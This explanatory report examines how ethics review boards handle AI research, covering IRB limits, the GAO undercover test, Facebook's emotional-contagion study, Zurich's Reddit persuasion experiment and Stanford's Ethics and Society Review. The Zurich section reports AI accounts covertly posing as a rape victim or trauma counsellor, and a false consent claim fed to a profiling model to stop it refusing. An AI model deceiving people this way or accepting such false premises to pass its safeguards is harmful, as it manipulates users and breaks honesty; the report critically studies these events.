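# Ethics review boards in AI research: how well they identify risks, pass them on and stop work

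## What review boards do and how to tell whether they work

An ethics review board is a standing group that examines research or products for ethical or safety risks. Universities, scientific conferences and companies use these boards to identify risks from artificial intelligence (AI) before they cause harm. Some boards can forbid a study, while others can only give advice.

The oldest kind of review board is the institutional review board (IRB), which most countries outside the United States call a research ethics committee. It usually sits at a university or hospital, and researchers need its approval before they begin a study on human beings. A conference ethics review happens after researchers have finished their work and submitted a paper. Referees flag papers that worry them, and a small group of ethics reviewers advises the conference on what to do. A company advisory board consists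 of experts, mostly outsiders, whom the company asks for opinions on its products. The company is free to ignore their conclusions. The newest kind is the internal safety committee of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its members, mostly employees, study test results and advise management on whether a model is safe enough to release.

Institutional review boards (IRBs) come from medicine. The National Institutes of Health issued the first American guidelines for protecting the subjects of medical research in 1953, according to a history by SACHRP (2023), a committee of outside advisers to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A scandal then led Congress to legislate. From 1932 the US Public Health Service had followed hundreds of African American men, some of them with syphilis, in a study at Tuskegee. Penicillin was the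 standard treatment by 1943, but the men with syphilis were not offered it until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. The Act required any institution that wanted HHS money for research on people to set up an IRB. In 1991 federal agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, which sets what an IRB must review and what it may consider.

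People who want oversight of AI often turn first to IRBs because they are familiar. *Governing AI-driven health research*, a paper in *Ethics & Human Research*, examines whether IRBs can provide that oversight and recommends ways to adapt them. Much of the difficulty comes from the wording of the Common Rule.

### Two limits in the Common Rule

The first limit is the definition of a human subject. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator (whether professional or student) conducting research" either obtains information or biological samples "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and studies them, or obtains, uses or generates "identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens". The National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* reprints a definition from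 January 1981 that is nearly the same.

This definition depends on a link between the investigator and a particular person. Private information covers behaviour that people can reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, and details they gave for one purpose and expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. A researcher who gathers millions of public posts to train a language model may therefore have no human subjects in the legal sense. Even if the posts identify their writers, a separate exemption covers secondary research on publicly available information. People whom the finished model later harms are not subjects either, because no investigator obtained information about them. A team that trains a system to find security holes in software may study no living individual, so an IRB would have nothing to review.

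The second limit applies to studies that do reach the board. An IRB weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that the study should yield. But under the regulation it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as "the possible effects of the research on public policy". The board therefore counts the value of the new knowledge in a study's favour but ignores the harm that others may do with that knowledge.

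Under the Common Rule, institutional review boards (IRBs) should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. One argument for this restriction is that IRB members have no special skill in forecasting and could otherwise block a study because they disliked the policies its findings might support. But the restriction excludes much of the danger in AI, which comes from what people do with a method or model once it exists. The Common Rule does require institutions to promptly report unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others", but only after something has gone wrong in a study the rule covers. Stanford University set up a separate board, the Ethics and Society Review, to consider the effects on society that IRBs leave aside.

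### Six questions to put to any board

A useful way to learn what a board can do is to follow a concern from the person who first has it to the person who can act on it, and to ask at each point what could stop it. The board's title is a poor guide. Six questions cover the route, and the table gives the answers for an IRB, based mainly on the text of the Common Rule.

| Question | Answer for an IRB |
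|---|---|
| Scope: must the project come to the board? | Yes, if a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates the research, it has human subjects and no exemption applies. Much privately funded research falls outside. |
| Information: what does the board get to see? | Chiefly the study plan and the consent form, as the researchers wrote them. The board may also observe the research or send someone to do so. |
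| Judgement: can it recognise the risk? | It has at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist. It may invite specialists, who cannot vote. |
| Escalation: where does a concern go? | Unanticipated problems and serious breaches go to the institution's officials, the federal agency concerned and HHS. |
| Authority: can the board stop the work? | Yes. It can refuse a study, demand changes, or suspend or end its approval. |
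| Independence: who appoints and pays it? | Usually the institution whose research it reviews. At least one member must come from outside, and members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review. |

Escalation here means passing a concern to someone with the authority to act on it, and authority to halt means the formal power to stop a study, a training run, an evaluation or a release. On paper, the IRB has strong authority to halt work. Its weak points for AI are scope, because many projects never go before it, and judgement, because five people who know medicine or psychology may not see what a model could do.

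Small procedural choices also affect the outcome. For minor changes and for listed types of study with minimal risk, HHS allows an expedited review, in which one experienced member can approve the study alone, but only the full board can refuse it. An IRB bases its decision mainly on a plan, which is one reason large drug trials often add a data monitoring committee, an independent group that sees the results while the trial runs.

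### Detection and false alarms

A board can miss a risky project or flag a harmless one, so measuring how well it works takes two figures. The detection rate is the share of risky projects that the board flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless projects that it flags. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Suppose that 1,000 projects come to a board and 10 of them would do serious harm. With a detection rate of 80%, the board flags 8 of the 10 and misses 2. Its false alarm rate is 5%, which sounds low, but there are 990 harmless projects, and 5% of 990 is about 50. So the board raises about 58 flags, of which 8 are right, or roughly one in seven. In general, if p is the share of projects that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate:

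share of flags that are right = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Most flags are wrong because harmful projects are rare. If only 1 project in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2 flags in 100 would be right. Better detection alone does little to make flags more reliable. A board that caught all 10 harmful projects would still be right in only about 17% of its flags. Halving the false alarm rate to 2.5% instead would raise that share to about 24%.

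A manager who dismisses all 58 flags is right in about 50 cases. Most of his dismissals do no harm, and each uneventful month gives him more reason to treat the next flag as noise. Reviewers learn to discount flags in the same way, without anyone being careless or dishonest, and the 8 harmful projects go ahead. Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because a board that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the projects correctly, compared with about 95% for the board in the example.

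A flag is still informative, because a flagged project has about a 14% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% for all projects and about 0.2% for those without a flag. That justifies a closer second review before anyone stops or approves the project. If a second reviewer with the same error rates checked the 58 flagged projects, they would flag about 9 again, and 6 of those would be harmful. However, the two reviews together would catch 6 harmful projects, instead of the 8 caught by the first review alone. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful when both read the same application and believe the same false statement in it.

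### What researchers have measured

Nobody has published a detection rate for IRBs. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) was the first systematic review of the American studies. According to CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*, Christine Grady later said that there were 45 studies from a period of 20 to 30 years and that none had tried to measure how effective IRBs were.

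A wider search had similar results. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, screened 4,234 titles and abstracts from the international literature and kept 198 studies. Of these, 147 (74%) assessed administrative processes and 7 (4%) focused on research participants. Researchers had counted the days to approval, the cost of running a board and, in one case, the sheets of A4 paper used. The team found no controlled trial of any review procedure, and no study that started from a theory of what makes a board good or effective.

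Such figures may help an administrator, but they cannot show whether anyone was safer. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness*, a 2015 article in *Contemporary Clinical Trials*, argues that more work on staffing, review times and consistency will not settle that question unless researchers also collect data on the welfare and rights of subjects. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, had raised the same objection to audits and accreditation, which look largely at structure and process.

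Some of the process studies do bear on judgement. Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at 10 large medical institutions, as summarised in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. In half of the reviews they did not compare risks with benefits, the central judgement the Common Rule requires of them. Members may have settled that question while reading before the meeting, but the pattern still suggests that boards give most attention to the document that is easiest to correct. Boards are also sometimes inconsistent. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a review of the evidence on the RAND website, includes cases in which boards asked for different and even competing revisions to identical protocols.

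### The undercover test of 2009

The closest thing to a direct test of detection is an undercover investigation by GAO between January 2008 and March 2009, which Kutz (2009) described to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. Investigators invented a medical device company whose only premises were a mailbox, and a researcher with a forged CV and medical licence. They also wrote a protocol (the detailed plan of a study) for a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The investigators sent the protocol to three independent IRBs, which are private boards that belong to no research institution. They chose these three because they appeared to require less initial paperwork than others.

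The first board voted unanimously to approve the study after requesting and receiving a consent form that a ten-year-old could read. In its minutes, the board described the device as "probably very safe". Its members had accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, which they could have checked in the FDA's online database. They also never saw the animal studies mentioned in the protocol. The second board asked for the animal results, and one of its employees later called the protocol "junk". A member of the third board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said his colleagues had voted unanimously to reject it. The investigators could not answer the second and third boards' questions and withdrew.

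Two of the three boards recognised that the device was dangerous, but none questioned the forged CV or licence. Even the careful boards relied on what the applicant chose to send them. The test cannot give a detection rate for IRBs in general, because it covered only three boards, which GAO had picked for their light paperwork. The investigators also sent no sound protocol for comparison, so the false alarm rate is unknown, and a board that rejected every application would have passed.

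The investigators also set up a fake IRB, which existed only as a website and a mailbox and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it paperwork for a new site in a trial that involved invasive surgery. HHS registered the fake board through an online form, then approved the fake device company's application to have that board oversee its research. HHS officials told Kutz that three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 such applications each month without checking the facts in them, and that more checking would not be worthwhile even with more staff. Yet representatives of one of the boards that had rejected the protocol said the company's HHS number had made it look credible.

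ProPublica identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB of Colorado. Coast said it had trusted its members' professional credentials. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported that the board agreed to take no new FDA-regulated studies and announced in April 2009 that it would close once other boards had taken over its work. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees IRBs, added a notice to its web pages that a board's registration is not evidence of its competence.

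GAO returned to the subject in January 2023, when the United States had about 2,300 IRBs. It found that OHRP had inspected an average of seven a year since 2010, fewer than 1% of those it oversees, and that the FDA had averaged 133. The inspections check whether boards follow the regulations. Neither agency had assessed whether IRB reviews protect people, although HHS's inspector general had urged work on measuring this in 1998. Part of the reason they hadn't is that the sponsor, the institution and the investigator also provide safeguards, and it is hard to separate an IRB's contribution from theirs. Independent boards, the kind GAO had tested, reviewed 48% of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012.

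GAO recommended that HHS find ways to measure review boards' effectiveness, and suggested mock protocols, similar to the one its own investigators had sent, as one possibility. HHS agreed. In October 2023 SACHRP advised more inspections, accreditation and training, but conceded that these are "proxies for quality and effectiveness". When GAO last updated the record, in June 2024, all four of its recommendations were still open, two of them partially addressed. SACHRP's termination took effect on 31 March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*. OHRP would have to do the measuring, but that spring the Trump administration cut it to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.

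### Why published failures are a biased sample

Without measured rates, anyone judging review boards has to rely largely on documented cases, most of which are failures. A case usually becomes public because something went wrong and a journalist, an investigator or an employee revealed it. In the illustrative example, the public might hear of the 2 harmful projects that the board missed but not of the 8 it caught, because dropped or redesigned projects don't make news. An outsider who did not know how many dangerous projects each board had received could not tell a board that caught 8 in 10 from one that caught 2 in 10, since both would be known for their failures.

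Other mistakes are even harder to detect. A board's decision to approve a reckless project will look sound if the project happens to do no harm. If the board blocks a harmless project, the researchers can never prove that it was harmless. Disclosure also varies. Federal agencies publish inspection findings, while a company can usually keep its safety committee's discussions private, so the organisation with the most recorded failures may simply be the one that discloses the most.

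Documented cases can show where a particular concern was dropped, if the record is detailed enough, but not how often boards fail. Coast's board, for example, had full authority to refuse the study, but its minutes show that members approved it because they took the applicant's word about the FDA.

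## The Reddit persuasion experiment and the Facebook study before it

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds (the lists of friends' posts that open the site) of 689,003 users without telling them, to test whether emotions spread between people online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock had joined the project from Cornell University.

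Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list of emotional words. Facebook hid some of the positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For control groups, Facebook hid a matching share of posts at random.

Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly gloomier posts. The share of positive words in their posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had a similarly small effect in the opposite direction. The researchers argued that on a site of Facebook's size even this would add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. By the same reasoning, an effect too weak to notice in most people could still harm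 a few vulnerable ones. The team counted words and never contacted the users, so nobody knows whether the experiment harmed anyone.

Cornell's IRB decided that it did not need to review the experiment. Facebook had run it for its own purposes, and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results, not data on individual users, so the board concluded that they were not engaged in research on human subjects. This follows from the Common Rule's definition of a human subject. But according to the paper's list of contributions, Guillory and Hancock had helped design the experiment. An academic can therefore help plan an intervention on hundreds of thousands of people without any review, as long as a company carries it out and keeps the data. Facebook was a private company not covered by the Common Rule, so it had no duty to consult an IRB.

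The journal did not fill the gap either. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper, told *The Atlantic* that the study had concerned her until the authors said their local board had approved it. After a public outcry, PNAS published an expression of concern in July 2014, which warns readers without retracting the paper. Its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, accepted that Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, but said the company's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The authors had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent.

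Some ethicists thought the outcry was misplaced. Michelle Meyer and several colleagues argued in *Nature* that Facebook constantly adjusts what its users see, and that condemning the company only when it studies and publishes the effects would lead to such trials being run in secret. This is a good reply to critics who object to the research but accept the everyday practice, though it leaves open who should have reviewed the study plan.

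In October 2014 Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced an internal review process for research. A panel of senior researchers and staff from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would look more closely at projects on deeply personal subjects, such as emotions, or on particular groups of people. All the panel's members worked for Facebook, and the company did not commit to publishing their decisions, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the panel has stopped any projects.

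### The experiment on r/changemyview

A decade later, researchers at the University of Zurich did take a plan for an online experiment to an ethics committee. They wanted to test whether large language models could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that shifts their view. The forum bans AI-generated comments.

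From November 2024 to March 2025, the team posted AI-written replies from accounts that passed as ordinary users. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports 34 accounts. It analyses an archive later released by the forum's moderators, which holds 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions. The total number of comments may have been higher, because The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

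The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software assigned each suitable post at random to one of three conditions:

- Generic: the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- Personalization: another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The models that wrote the replies received these guesses.
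- Community aligned: a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas wrote the replies.

In each case the system produced 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes, so that the reply would look human. The team said a researcher had checked every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

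Many of the comments contained invented life stories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) summarised a post by the moderators, who said the accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the writer claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity in 43% of the comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%.

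The profiling also depended on a false statement. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the team's instructions to the model that guessed users' traits. The team told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. No user had consented. The false statement was probably meant to keep the model from refusing, in which case the researchers disabled another safeguard.

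In the draft, the team reported that 18% of personalized comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of generic ones, 9% of community-aligned ones and about 3% of comments by human users. The team described the AI as three to six times as persuasive as people.

That claim needs some caution, partly because no journal had reviewed it. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed 478, because it dropped posts that were later deleted. It did not state whether it also removed deleted posts from the human baseline. If it did not, the comparison may favour the AI, since people who delete their posts may be less likely to award deltas. The Decoder's totals, which cover every comment, give a success rate of about 8%. This is still well above the human figure, but the two counts may not be directly comparable. A delta also shows only that someone credited an argument on a forum, and the team did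 not check whether the change of mind lasted.

Profiling users to personalize comments was the most intrusive part of the design, and the experiment produced no clear evidence that it made the arguments more persuasive. Personalized comments did one percentage point better than generic ones, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely (13% to 25% against 12% to 23%). The researchers could not have known this in advance, but a review board might have asked them to try the generic version first.

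### What the committee advised

According to a follow-up by Retraction Watch, the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the study in April 2024, as one of four in a larger project. A university spokesperson said the submission covered the use of chatbots "in online forums and subreddits", in a press report archived by the AI Incident Database. According to another archived article, the committee received notice of the study only in the month before the story broke. The 2024 date is more plausible, because by the time of the later notice the experiment had finished and advice on how to run it would have been useless. The later notice may have been the moderators' complaint.

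The committee told the researchers that the study was "exceptionally challenging". According to the university's statement to 404 Media, the committee advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The last two recommendations, made months before the first comment was posted, addressed the problems that the moderators later complained about.

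The university said that the committee's assessments are "recommendations that are not legally binding" and that the researchers themselves are responsible for carrying out a project. This is partly because of Swiss law. The Human Research Act requires approval from a cantonal ethics committee for research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the body. A study of persuasion falls outside the act, so the faculty's own advisory procedure applied instead.

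The researchers went ahead without telling the users or the moderators, and broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. Their draft still said that the university's Ethics Committee had approved the study. A journal editor reading that would have had no reason to ask what the committee had advised. Fiske had been similarly reassured by the supposed approval of the Facebook study.

The study also changed after the review. The moderators said the committee had authorised "values-based arguments", and that the team switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it first. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, also describes the project as going further than the board had approved. The draft fits this account, because none of its three conditions is based on values. The University of Zurich did not address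 the switch in its statement to 404 Media. If the moderators are right, the committee never assessed the profiling of users, which was a new privacy risk.

### What happened after the complaint

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. In their message, which Retraction Watch quoted, they apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study. The moderators complained to the university and asked it, among other things, to prevent publication. They told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April, after more than a month of correspondence.

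The complaint went back to the faculty's ethics commission, which replied that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The commission said it had no power to block publication and argued that suppressing the paper would be disproportionate in any case: "This project yields important insights, and the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal." It is hard to see what evidence the commission had for calling the risks minimal, since nobody had yet asked the users, most of whom did not know they had taken part.

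The moderators were concerned about harm to the community. "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals," they wrote, as quoted in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*. They feared that publication would encourage other researchers to run similar experiments. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were debating with people. An assessment that considers participants one at a time can miss a loss of trust across the community.

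On 28 April Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. According to Swissinfo, Zurich's data protection commissioner was also concerned about the profiling, but first had to establish whether the university or the individual researchers were responsible for it.

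The paper did not appear in a journal, although copies of the draft remain online. The timing suggests that the publicity and the legal threat mattered more than the ethics procedure, which had just ended with a defence of publication. The committee said it would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The university promised to investigate and to review its assessment procedures, but did not say that the committee's advice would become binding.

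The six questions give different answers for the two experiments:

| Question | Facebook | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cornell's IRB held that the study did not need its review. | The study went to a faculty committee. |
| Information | The IRB did not assess the experiment itself. | The committee saw a plan, which the team later changed without consulting it, according to the moderators. |
| Judgement | Untested. | The committee recognised the problems with consent and platform rules, but the university later called the risks minimal. |
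| Escalation | Critics reached the journal's editor after publication. | The moderators' complaint went back to the faculty's own ethics commission. |
| Authority | The IRB had no power over Facebook. | The committee could only advise. |
| Independence | Facebook's later panel consisted of employees. | The committee belonged to the researchers' own university. |

### Did the experiment have to be secret?

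The researchers' main defence was public benefit. Most earlier studies of AI persuasion had used paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, and people may behave differently in real arguments. Anyone planning to manipulate opinion with AI would not disclose it, so a realistic test could not disclose it either. Given the importance of the topic, the team wrote, "it was crucial to conduct a study of this kind", even though it broke the forum's rules. The team also pointed out that people come to r/changemyview to hear arguments against their own views.

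This argument has some merit, because telling each user that a reply came from an AI would have changed what the team wanted to measure. Research ethics also allows deception in some circumstances. A specialist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) said that such a study should carry no more risk than daily life, that no other method should be able to answer the question, and that the likely knowledge should justify waiving consent. The specialist added that the researchers should tell participants about the deception as soon as possible afterwards, explain the reason for it, and let them withdraw their data.

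The Zurich study did badly on the first of these tests. The specialist thought the AI's pose as a trauma therapist would probably have ruled out a low-risk classification, because people do not share traumatic experiences in everyday life. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The team could have avoided the persona problem by telling the AI not to invent a rape or an ethnic identity, while still hiding that an AI was writing.

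Other methods could answer some of the same questions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had informed consent from every participant and approval from boards at Oxford, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found an effect even when users knew the bot was an AI. Their study had funding from the University of Zurich's political science department. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving live users.

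None of these is a full substitute. Survey participants know about the experiment, disclosed bots only show how people respond when they know they are talking to a bot, and downloaded discussions can't show how people would respond to new comments. If the aim was to measure persuasion of people who suspected nothing, some secrecy was unavoidable.

But the team could have told the moderators about the experiment while keeping it secret from individual users. The specialist in Horizons compared the forum to a school, where researchers ask the administration before they study the pupils. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, and they could have kept the details from members. Given the forum's rules, they might well have refused. If the team had accepted that refusal, it could not have run the study, or at least not this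 version of it. But researchers who don't ask because they might be refused are making the decision for the community.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends researchers' right to study technology companies, also rejected the public-interest defence, in a statement archived by the AI Incident Database. Its position carries some weight because its members often need to study platforms whose owners would rather not cooperate. Breaking a company's rules can be justified in such research, but deceiving the platform's users is harder to defend.

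### How common the gaps are

Two reports examine whether ethics committees in general can handle this kind of work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, published *Looking before we leap* (2022) after eight interviews and workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched *Artificial intelligence-related health research* in September 2026. Both rest on expert judgement and earlier literature, so neither can estimate what share of risky projects committees miss. The reports largely agree on why committees miss such projects, though they were published nearly four years apart.

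Many AI projects fall outside the definition of human-subjects research, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, and this is one gap in ethics review. WHO gives the example of a model that is trained to recognise breast cancer on existing mammograms and tested on other stored images. The researchers never meet a patient, but the work still raises questions about privacy, consent and the treatment of the workers who label the images. WHO also suggests that developers may be doing research on people without realising it when they adapt a large model for local use or improve an algorithm with the help of crowd workers.

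WHO's main example is a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and Britain's National Health Service that transferred identifiable patient records without explicit consent. Both parties said that consent was implied, and no research ethics committee reviewed the project. WHO suggests that they may have been willing to avoid review while the rules were unclear. The project would also have gone unreviewed if they had honestly believed it was not research. A clearer definition of research would help more with that kind of misunderstanding than with deliberate avoidance.

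Reddit research shows the same pattern. A 2021 study cited in Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025) found that only 13.9% of the papers it examined mentioned an ethics board or a similar term. Some of the others may have had a review without reporting it, and many may not have needed one. Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis of the Zurich comments was exempt from review because it dealt with public posts by machines and included no personal information. Sending every such study to a full committee would waste the committee's time.

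WHO warns that the volume and speed of AI research could overwhelm ethics committees. Simply widening the scope of review would add to their workload, and reviewing more harmless studies would produce more false alarms. One option WHO describes is to sort projects by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does for products, and to reserve full review for the riskiest. Catching harmful studies would then depend largely on sorting them correctly. Zurich's commission regarded the risks of the Reddit experiment as minimal even after the complaint, so a similar study might have been assigned a lighter review.

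The second gap is a lack of expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute says committee members are often unpaid volunteers without the time or training to examine an AI proposal properly. It lists studies that passed institutional review and later caused controversy, including image-recognition systems that supposedly identified homosexuality or criminality from pictures of people. WHO still found in 2026 that committees lacked expertise, training and support, and that only some had worked AI principles into their reviews. Exceptions include the Indian Council of Medical Research, which issued guidelines in 2023 with a procedure and a checklist for committees reviewing medical AI.

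Training would probably not have made the Zurich review effective. The committee knew enough to warn the researchers about consent and the platform's rules, but it could not make them follow its advice. With more technical knowledge, it might have asked what identities the chatbots would claim, though the researchers could have ignored any advice on that as well.

The third gap, one-time approval before the work starts, fits Zurich better. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that many harms become visible only later in a project. WHO concludes that committees examine AI research too early, sometimes before researchers or participants understand the risks. A drug study usually needs new supplies and procedures before it can change direction, whereas a researcher running a language model study can change what participants experience by editing a few lines of instructions.

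In the US, the Common Rule requires researchers to report proposed changes to the IRB and wait for its approval, unless an immediate hazard to subjects forces them to act. But the board depends on researchers to recognise that a change matters and to report it. Since the 2018 revision, studies that qualify for expedited review generally no longer need a yearly review. This saves effort on low-risk work, but if a study was misclassified at the start, the board may never look at it again.

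The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended reviewing high-risk projects at several stages, such as when data collection begins and again before publication. A check when data collection began could have revealed the Zurich team's switch to profiling, and perhaps its invented identities, in time to protect users, but a check before publication would have been too late. Repeated reviews cost more, which is a problem for committees that already rely on volunteers, so the Institute asked research institutions and funders to pay for members' time and for outside experts.

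## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review and the NeurIPS ethics review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) examines AI projects before the researchers receive their grant money. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, examines them after the researchers have finished the work and written a paper. Both consider risks to society, which IRBs should not consider under US rules.

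### How the Stanford review works

The ESR began in 2020 as a pilot with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which gives grants to researchers at the university. Its organisers, professors of computer science, political science, bioethics and philosophy, were looking for leverage over AI researchers, who often need funding but can carry out most projects at Stanford without IRB review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the process and evaluates its first year.

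A team that applies for a grant adds a statement, usually about a page long, on the harm its work could do. *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the Stanford review's instructions for applicants, suggests three parts for each risk: a description, a principle that researchers in the field should follow to reduce it, and a specific commitment in the project's design. Applicants should consider what happens when a company sells the research or a government bases a policy on it. In early statements, teams named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began asking applicants what they would do about it.

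HAI first judges the proposals on their merits and forwards only those it wants to fund. At least two professors on the panel read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, a score the researchers never see. The panelists' first comments are anonymous because they are judging colleagues. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which teams must reply before it will recommend them. The panel's chairs email or meet with each of these teams until they are satisfied with its plans, then report to HAI, which releases the money.

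HAI insisted on keeping the final decision, so its leadership decides if a team and the panel cannot agree. The panel can therefore delay a grant or advise against it, but cannot refuse one.

### One risk, from statement to commitment

One of the first grants went to a project in medicine and electrical engineering on sensing people's stress at work. In their statement, the researchers acknowledged that oppressive employers and repressive governments might use the technology for surveillance. They promised to take privacy and users' control seriously, but did not give a principle or explain how the design would protect anyone. The panel sent the statement back and asked for specific features.

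A fuller answer, in wording invented here but modelled on the organisers' examples, might read:

- Risk: an employer could use the sensor to find out which workers are under stress and dismiss them.
- Principle: the people whom a sensor monitors should control what it records.
- Commitment: the software will run on the worker's own device, and the readings will stay there.

A panelist might then ask what would stop a manufacturer from sending the readings to the employer anyway, or whether a worker could refuse to wear the device.

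The real team's reply addressed data protection but still did not cover what might happen after the sensor went on sale. After further discussion, the researchers committed to explaining the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel considered this enough for the level of risk. The explanations may influence other engineers, but a company that copies the sensor can leave the privacy features out.

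In another case, the panel recommended a project without requiring a reply to its objection. The team was building models to analyse satellite-type images for sustainability research. It wrote that authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states already had the data to build their own. The panelists objected that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it.

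The panel got firmer promises from a team that planned AI tutoring systems for schools. It worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would favor the students who were easiest to keep over poorer students, who drop out more often. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team agreed to test the system with diverse groups of students, to work with experts on educational equity, and to design it for use with a teacher in the room. An outsider could later check whether the team kept these commitments.

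### The first-year evaluation

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, 6 for large grants and 35 for seed grants, which are smaller sums for early-stage ideas. It asked 16 teams (39%) to respond to its concerns: all 6 large-grant teams and 10 of the seed-grant teams. Three of the seed-grant teams had to respond more than once. The panel eventually supported every project.

In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists raised at least one risk that the researchers had not mentioned. For each of the most common concerns, the table shows the number of proposals in which the researchers raised it and the number in which the panel raised it in response.

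| Concern | Researchers | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| People missing from the data or the intended users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that belong to an IRB, such as participants' consent | 14 | 6 |
| Affected people left out of design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Deliberate misuse | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel's counts are lower in most rows partly because panelists had less reason to raise points the researchers had already covered. Harm to particular groups is the exception, and researchers seem to have been most likely to overlook it. Panelists were better at finding problems than at solving them, and offered specific mitigation strategies in only 6 of the 35 cases. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped the team decide whether its project's benefits outweighed the risks.

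Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the seed projects, and people from 23 of the 35 projects responded. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, as did 67% of those who had at least one exchange with the panel. All respondents said they would submit to the review again, but 37% of those whose projects had passed immediately would do so only if HAI required it.

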